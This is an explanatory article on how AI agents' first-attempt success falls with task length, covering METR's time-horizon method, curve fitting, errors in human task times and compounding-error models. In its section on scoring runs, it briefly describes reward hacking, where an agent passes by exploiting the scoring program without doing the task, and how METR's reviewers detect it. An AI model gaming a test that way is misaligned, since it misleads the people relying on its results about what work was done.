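# Why AI agents succeed at short tasks on the first attempt but need iteration on longer ones

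## What counts as a first attempt, and what makes a task long

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, such as a command line, and reads the results before acting again. Agents often complete a job of a few minutes correctly on the first try, but a person usually has to correct their work on a job of several hours. The pattern holds even inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Explaining the decline requires clear definitions, because people use "first attempt" and "long" to mean several different things.

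### Two requests

Suppose a developer at an invoicing software company gives this task to an agent with access to the company's code: "Invoice totals come out one cent too high when a discount applies, and the test for discounted totals fails. Fix it." Someone who knows the code would need perhaps ten minutes. The developer has described the symptom and roughly where to look, and the task is done when the failing test passes. The agent still has to find the faulty line and choose a repair, but hardly anyone will mind which sensible repair it picks.

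In the afternoon the same developer types, "Let customers export their invoices." This is about a day's work, but she has specified almost nothing beyond the capability itself. She hasn't said which file format to use, whether the export should cover every invoice or a chosen period, or whether any employee of the customer may download it or only an administrator. She also hasn't said what to do for a customer with 200,000 invoices, whose export will time out, or whether to build on the old reporting module, which the team plans to retire next month. She has views on most of this, including some she will only discover when she sees the wrong answer. The agent will decide all of these points anyway, because it can't write the code without doing so.

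So the feature takes more work and leaves more open. Office tasks that take more work usually do leave more open, but they don't have to. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks to test agents on. One takes a person about nine minutes and, much like the one-cent error, involves finding and fixing a bug, in this case in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another takes eight hours and involves speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with the aim of making it thirty times faster while keeping all its functions. This second task is long but has a numerical target, so if agents fail at it, the reason isn't a vague request.

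### How an agent works through a request

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The model then responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

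To fix the one-cent bug, the agent might run the failing test and read the error, search for the function that computes discounts, open the file, change the rounding, rerun the test, run the rest of the tests, and report that the bug is gone. That is six actions and a closing message. For the export feature, the agent repeats the same loop many more times, and it can't learn from any command output which file format the customers want.

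Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the agent works from whatever the prompt contains. The prompt has to fit the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. This limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's own output counts towards it. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and fill the context window. Codex handles this by compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter stand-in once it passes a set size, and the agent continues from there. The day-long feature may well pass the context limit, while the ten-minute bug will rarely come near it.

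Scaffolds differ in ways that affect results. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, chooses a scaffold for each new model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In some scaffolds the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best, as METR researcher David Rein says in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025. A success rate therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. But a scaffold can't supply ability that the model lacks. Rein says that GPT-2, a model from 2019, fails even when run in one.

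### The first attempt

A first attempt is one complete run, from the request to the submitted result, without human help or correction. During that run, the agent may run tests, notice that its repair broke something else, abandon its approach and start over. A first attempt can last for hours and include dozens of revisions.

In Bolin's example of such correction, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's readme file. The agent adds one and reports back, and the user replies that it isn't bad but the bike shed is missing. The first attempt ends with the agent's report. Iteration is the rounds that follow, in which a person or an outside check responds to the result and the agent revises it. More testing by the agent probably wouldn't have caught the omission, since only the user knew the bike shed belonged in the diagram. It also counts as iteration if the invoicing company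 runs its own acceptance tests on the submitted feature and sends the failures back to the agent.

Questions from the agent complicate the definition of a first attempt. Suppose the agent stops after five minutes to ask whether the export should be a spreadsheet or a PDF. In the loop, a question ends the turn just as a finished feature does, and the developer's answer is human help, so on a strict reading the run no longer counts as a first attempt. That reading penalizes the agent for asking, which is often the sensible thing to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, reports that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. METR's measurements avoid this problem because, according to its note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026),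 none of its tasks involve a back-and-forth with a human.

METR launches six independent runs of each task. Each run starts from the original request and uses nothing from the other five, so the six runs are separate first attempts rather than iteration.

Developers often say that an agent "one-shotted" a task when its first attempt succeeded, though that attempt usually involves more than a single burst of text. METR uses "in one shot" more narrowly, for an agent that writes a piece of code in a single pass where a person would build it up in stages. This can happen many times within one run. "One-shot prompting", by contrast, means putting one worked example in the prompt, while "zero-shot" means none and "few-shot" means several. An agent can succeed on its first attempt even when the prompt contains no examples.

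### Four kinds of length

When someone calls a task long, they may mean the time a skilled person would need for it (human time), the time the agent spends on it (running time), the number of actions the agent takes, or the amount of text it reads and writes.

Human time and running time are the easiest to confuse. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and look fewer things up. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile turn about 42 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person that long. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because METR's five hours measure how hard a task is under ideal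 conditions with no interruptions, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran for real users, who do interrupt.

Running time also adds up across agents that work in parallel. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. This figure measures how much the researchers use agents, and the same total could come from a thousand small jobs or a few large ones.

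The number of actions an agent takes is a flawed measure of task length, even though it sounds more objective, because it depends heavily on the user's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives an average of around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output per prompt, with about four prompts in a typical session. In typical sessions, a novice's prompt set off about five actions and 600 words, while an expert's set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words. The gap appeared within every kind of work and every band of estimated task value.

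A task can also involve a lot of text but few actions. On METR's longer tasks, Rein told AXRP, models took something like 10 to 50 actions, under a limit of about 8 million tokens. One reason for such a high limit is that a model may reason at length before each action. The token count rises further if it includes what the model rereads. Suppose each action adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After 50 actions the history holds 100,000 tokens, but a scaffold that resends the whole history each time has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million. Providers can reuse their earlier computation on the repeated part, which is why Rein thinks those tokens should be counted differently.

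Human time became the usual measure mainly because METR wanted a single scale that would run from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of ten hours, and so from GPT-2 to current models. Human time also doesn't depend on the agent being tested, and readers have some sense of what an hour of work is. Rein considered asking people how hard a task is, or counting how many of them fail at it, but he expects both to track expertise, which is a poor guide to what is hard for agents. Models solve olympiad problems that very few people can solve, yet fail at ordinary errands. The number of actions a task inherently requires was closer to what he wanted to measure, but he called it "problematic and mushy", and METR's attempts to analyse it have yielded little.

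At least one result fits poorly with measuring task length by human time. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR's note describes the lack of correlation as still unexplained.

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave issues from METR's own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The invoice export might take a day for the developer who wrote the product and a week for a new hire, and the new hire's time better predicts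 the agent's chances.

METR's prototype of a long task is debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed. A large amount of work isn't enough to make a task long. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

### Candidate explanations

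Models have probably had more practice on short tasks, which are easier to construct and cheaper to train on. That may be how the weakness arose, but it leaves open what goes wrong during a run. Work on METR's evaluations has produced five candidates:

- Long tasks are less well defined and demand judgement or taste. A ten-line function works or it doesn't, while eight hours of software work involve design choices that are hard to score.
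- Long tasks require narrow expertise, often practical know-how that is difficult to look up.
- Long tasks take more steps, and each step carries a small chance of a fatal error.
- Long runs take the model into unfamiliar territory, well beyond the length of most of its training examples. Its own mistakes also pile up in the context window and make further mistakes more likely, which researchers call self-conditioning.
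- Long tasks require management of time and other resources, including the decision to drop an approach that isn't working.

Expertise is the least convincing of these explanations for METR's results. Many of the suite's longer tasks require specialist knowledge, such as one in which the agent must find two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old cryptographic function. But the models appear to know the relevant fields well. On AXRP, Rein similarly doubts that tasks that require years of study for people are the bottleneck for AI. Expertise could still matter a good deal outside METR's three main fields of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

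Vague requests can't fully explain why agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR's staff write their tasks to be well specified and score them automatically, yet success still falls with length. Vagueness may explain more of the decline in ordinary work, since Kwa and colleagues found that among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones.

The same paper has some evidence on management. It classifies 16 of 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as cases where the agent gave up too early. Among 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, with 12 cases, compared with 2 for o1. These samples are small and come from old models, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents. They suggest, though, that the typical failure changes from one generation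 of models to the next.

People who use agents every day tend to offer two other explanations: the agent lost track of something it needed, or it misread what they wanted. Nobody seems to have counted how often users say so. The closest evidence is Anthropic's sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, in which the largest category, at 32%, was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. When the agent stopped on its own, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself assigned these categories, and "missing context" combines information the agent lost with information it never had. An agent that read in the first hour that the reporting module would be retired, and built the invoice export on it in the fourth, has lost information. If nobody ever mentioned the retirement, a better memory would not have helped.

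## Measuring how first-attempt success falls with task length

To choose among these explanations, we first need to measure the decline. METR has published the outcomes of about 64,000 runs, according to the counts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical study of the same data. METR uses these outcomes to calculate each agent's time horizon, usually for a 50% success rate but sometimes for 80%. Some steps in the calculation substantially affect the result.

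### Choosing tasks and timing people

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, uses 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take from about a minute, for looking up a fact on Wikipedia, to around 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench and are open-ended machine learning research problems of eight hours each.

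Many benchmark designers choose problems because current models fail them. If METR had done that only with its long tasks, the selection alone would make success fall with length. The HCAST designers aimed for realistic tasks instead, and METR's staff wrote all the seconds-long tasks before seeing any agent attempt them.

METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The first paper draws on more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. One very slow tester therefore distorts the figure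 less than it would an ordinary average.

METR relies on an expert's judgement for tasks that have no usable human times, either because nobody tried them or because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that this applies to 29% of tasks in the current suite. The other tasks typically had about four human attempts each.

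### Running and scoring the agents

A program scores each of an agent's runs. When the score is continuous, as with a speed-up, METR sets a threshold for success, so every run counts as a pass or a fail.

The scoring is only partly automatic. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review these and settle the final score. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens. They restart runs when the testing infrastructure breaks, so these crashes don't count against the agent, and the success rate is in this respect higher than what a user would see. An evaluation of about 1,000 runs should take a day but usually takes a week or two.

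### Fitting the curve

The next step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which one can rewrite as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task with human time t. The parameters h and β are fitted for each agent. The 50% time horizon is h, since S(h) = 1/2 whatever the value of β, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

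β is easier to grasp in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula makes the odds equal to (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, and if β is 2, doubling the length cuts them to a quarter. The logarithm of the odds is then a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time, which is why statisticians call this a logistic fit on log time.

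METR uses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because making a 3×3 crossword tests almost the same thing as making a 5×5 one. Each task's weight is one over the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of four counts half as much as a task on its own. To estimate the margin of error, METR resamples families, tasks and runs at random many times and refits the curve each time.

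The same two numbers give the 80% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.58, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by only a third.

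An 80% horizon comes from the fitted curve rather than from a separate measurement of reliability. As METR points out, a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a new model does better on very long tasks that it still mostly fails, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can drop even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

A good fit also does not show that the logistic formula describes what happens inside a run. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as "a convenient functional form". On those puzzles, a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs ranked the models in much the same order.

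### An invented example

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks at each of five lengths, with five runs per task, for a total of 20 runs at each length. The numbers below are invented and unusually tidy.

| Human time | Successful runs out of 20 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
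| 256 minutes | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

The agent succeeds half the time on 64-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Each row's task is four times as long as the one above it and has a third of the odds of success, so 4^β must equal 3, which makes β about 0.79. The 80% horizon is 64 × (1/4)^(1/0.79), or about 11 minutes. The curve also predicts success rates for untested lengths, such as about 17% on an eight-hour task. Real results scatter around the curve, so a computer has to search for the best-fitting 50% horizon and β, but the logic is the same.

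The table doesn't show how success varies between tasks of the same length, which matters to anyone waiting for a result. Ten successes in 20 runs at 64 minutes could mean that the agent has an even chance on each of the four tasks, or that it always succeeds on two and always fails on the other two. Both cases produce the same horizon.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon at the time. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all passes or all fails, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent draws from the standard curve. A 50% success rate at a given length therefore mostly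 reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly luck from one run to the next.

### How the horizons have grown

METR first published its results in March 2025, reporting that the best models at the time succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than about four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The strongest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The fitted curve falls more gradually than METR's description suggests. With a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, the formula gives success rates of about 90% at four minutes and 21% at four hours.

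Those boundaries are long out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The table shows some of those models, along with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
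| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The top five rows predate a correction that METR made in March 2026. The fitting software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

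METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter from that month, says the model had reached the upper end of the range. As of August, the page's update log showed no later additions.

The estimated growth rate of the 50% horizon depends on the starting date. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. For models since 2023 METR gives 131 days, and for those since 2024, 89 days. On the earlier suite of 170 tasks, those last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have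 a slightly different spread of difficulty.

METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The update also includes more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, where models remain weaker. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023 but much shorter than the doubling time for the full trend since 2019.

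### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent's success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which leaves little to fix an upper bound. Curves that cross 50% at 8 hours and at 40 hours may then fit the results almost equally well. As a result, the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

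The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and none longer than 30 hours. The extra tasks helped lower the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

The earlier suite also had too few tasks at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours, the range that frontier models passed through in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon, even by accident, by training on similar material.

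METR tested the effect of leaving out the roughly 15% of its task suite that is publicly available. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks still in the suite, including one that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 passed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the five. METR considers the scores legitimate, rather than a sign that the model had seen the tasks before, because Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimization problems of this kind. METR sees the result as an example of how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

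Failures on very short tasks also distort estimates at the top of the range. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks of a few seconds, yet models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes a strong model's curve cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced every result below 15 minutes with a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only raise its success rate. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Across the reasonable curve shapes METR tried, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

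### Errors in the human times

So far this section has treated the human times as exact, but in January METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The rest are estimates, and some look doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* cites one task that the dataset lists at 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard version.

METR worked out how large the errors in task lengths usually are by comparing testers with one another and expert estimates with later measurements. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimated at eight hours could therefore be a two-hour task.

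Such errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times include more overestimates than underestimates, just as the highest scorers on a noisy exam tend to have been lucky. A model that passes a task listed at 16 hours may have done only eight hours' worth of work. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggests that frontier models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

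Another correction goes the opposite way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the human times in November and accounted for attempts that METR leaves out because the person failed. If three people spend six hours on a task without finishing and a fourth finishes in two, two hours understates how long the task takes. Counting the failures raises the estimated length of many tasks, which increases horizons by 28 to 47%.

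If both corrections are right, they nearly cancel, because a 30% reduction followed by a rise of 28 to 47% leaves the horizon within about 10% of where it started. This calculation is rough, since nobody has applied both corrections in one model and METR's is very uncertain. Even so, not all the errors in human times make agents look more capable than they are.

ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. But if all the testers were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves the time between doublings unchanged.

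However, an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, who would finish them faster than a typical professional. Long tasks would then look too short compared with easy ones, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. A single author also did the analysis, using code written almost entirely by AI, so its exact percentages are less certain than its general finding that trends are more reliable than individual horizons.

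### Human testers fail on long tasks too

The people METR hired didn't always succeed either. Kwa and colleagues report 236 successes in 249 attempts (95%) on the seconds-long tasks and 286 in 558 (51%) on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, most of which take much longer.

The human success rate measures something different from an agent's, so it doesn't show that people have a time horizon that agents only need to match. An agent's rate describes one system that tries the same task several times and keeps working until it submits or hits a limit. The human rate combines results from many people, some of whom may have been given a task outside their specialty. They were also contractors told to work fast, and some may have given up on a task they could have finished with another day and a reason to care. Employees usually have that time and motivation, as well as colleagues to ask.

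A further problem is that METR bases task lengths on how long these same people took when they succeeded. If most testers fail a difficult task and one expert solves it in an hour, METR lists it as a one-hour task, and the failures lower the human success rate at one hour. METR measures agents on the same scale but did not use their results to set it.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless fits a logistic curve to the human results and finds the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the testers. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The growth is probably faster partly because the human and model curves fall at similar rates, so a small improvement in the model moves the point where they cross a long way. The crossing point also depends on the human success rate, so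 if the testers gave up too easily, agents would seem to overtake people sooner than they really do.

### Where extra length makes little difference

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes the task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption with item-response theory, a statistical method used in standardized testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together from right and wrong answers. They treated 26 AI models as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

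In their fuller model, the log-odds of success are α − βθ, where α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the same for every AI. Difficulty depends partly on how long the task takes a human, and partly on the task's family and characteristics specific to that task. Difficulty never decreases as human time increases, but the shape of that curve is estimated from the data, whereas in METR's version it would have to be a straight line.

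The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks within that stretch still differ a good deal in difficulty for an agent, but the time they take a person does little to predict which ones are hard. A ten-minute task like the developer's rounding bug is, on average, about as hard as one that takes three minutes or 25.

To check that the bend wasn't due to chance, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 scores, though for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, all the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch doesn't cast doubt on a horizon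 of several hours.

Extending an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covered. The rise could flatten again or become much steeper, and checks that assume a straight line wouldn't detect the change.

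## Calculating what small error rates do over a long task

One of the candidate explanations, that fatal errors become more likely as steps add up, is simple enough to turn into a calculation. Suppose a task has n steps, and at each one the agent makes an unrecoverable mistake with probability ε. The agent has to get through all n steps, so its chance of success is

(1 − ε)^n

A given error rate does little harm over a few steps and a great deal over hundreds.

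| Steps | Success if ε = 5% | Success if ε = 1% | Success if ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | practically zero | 0.7% | 61% |

An agent with a 1% chance of error on each action would fix the one-cent invoice bug, which took six actions, 94% of the time. If the export feature took 500 actions, the same agent would almost never get it right.

The agent's chance of success drops to one half after about 0.69/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step. That is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% per step doubles the length of task that the agent finishes half the time, though it would add only half a percentage point to the agent's score on a test of single steps.

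The formula can also give the error rate per action from the overall success rate. Agents took roughly 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks. A 50% success rate implies a fatal error in 6.7% of actions for a 10-action task, and in 1.4% for a 50-action task. If this account is right, an agent can get over 90% of its actions right and still have only an even chance of completing several hours of work.

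### Recovery, hard steps and shared causes

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, that every step is equally likely to fail, and that errors at different steps are independent, none of which is exactly true.

Agents repair some of their mistakes, since they run tests and read error messages. An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten has an ε of 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 500 steps with no uncorrected mistakes rises from under 1% to 61%. Getting better at noticing errors can therefore help as much as making fewer of them. But the repair rate surely varies with the kind of error. A misspelled function name produces an error message within seconds, while a decision to build on a reporting module that the team plans to retire may produce none. Counting an agent's visible mistakes is a poor way to estimate ε, because ε is the rate of mistakes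 that remain uncorrected when the agent submits its work.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If 99 steps each carry a 0.1% risk of failure and one carries a 40% risk, the agent succeeds 54% of the time, about the same as on 100 steps with a 0.6% risk each. A person could take over the one hard step, whereas 100 small risks call for checks throughout the task. Success would probably fall with length in both cases, because a longer task is more likely to contain a hard step.

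Errors can share a cause, too. If an agent makes no fatal errors in half of its codebases and makes them at 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts 37% success over 100 steps. Its actual success rate is 57%, the average of 100% and 13%, because the errors are concentrated in tasks it was likely to fail anyway. But if an early error makes later ones more likely, as in self-conditioning, the error rate rises during the run and success falls faster than the formula predicts.

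### A half-life for agents

The formula also depends on the number of steps, and nobody can say exactly what a step is. Toby Ord (2025) avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by measuring a task's length by how long it takes a human. He assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of human work.

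Call that rate λ. If we divide the task into ever shorter slices, (1 − ε)^n turns into e^(−λt), where t is the task's human time. The agent's 50% horizon h is the length at which this equals one half, which makes λ equal to ln 2/h. Substituting gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so h is the agent's half-life, measured in human time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

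This version assumes only that the chance of success depends on the total time a human would need, however the work is divided, so the steps no longer have to be equal. An agent would have the same chance of completing one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply complete a two-day task by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

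From the half-life alone, one can work out the horizon for any success rate p, which is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Success rate required | Horizon as a fraction of the half-life | With a half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 minute |

Ord fitted exponential curves to METR's results for six agents. Overall, they matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. The strongest agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them, 0.25, was close enough to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard, given the noise in the data. A constant hazard could also explain why the two horizons had doubled at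 almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, because halving the hazard doubles every horizon.

Ord didn't test the fit formally, and he called the results suggestive. The results for humans didn't appear to fit the model. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would mean a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from failed subtasks, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

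### Testing the half-life on Claude Opus 4.6

Newer agents depart further from the constant-hazard prediction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Under constant hazard, its 80% horizon should be 3 hours 51 minutes, but METR gives 1 hour 16 minutes. That figure includes a 9% increase from adjusting for errors in the human times, so the unadjusted figure would be about 70 minutes. Both reported horizons come from the Time Horizon 1.1 suite after the 3 March correction, so the mismatch isn't due to mixing releases.

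Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 0.10 times its 50% horizon, rather than the 0.32 expected under constant hazard. On 70-minute tasks, constant hazard implies a 7% failure rate, but METR's fitted curve gives 20%. Beyond the 50% horizon, the fitted curve gives a higher chance of success than constant hazard does, about 40% compared with 25% on a 24-hour task.

Some of this discrepancy comes from METR's method, because failures on very short tasks and errors in the human times both flatten the fitted curve. After adjusting for those errors, METR got usable results from four curve shapes, each fitted with and without the public tasks. In all eight combinations, the 80% horizon is between 0.17 and 0.23 of the 50% horizon. These point estimates are very uncertain, but all are below 0.32.

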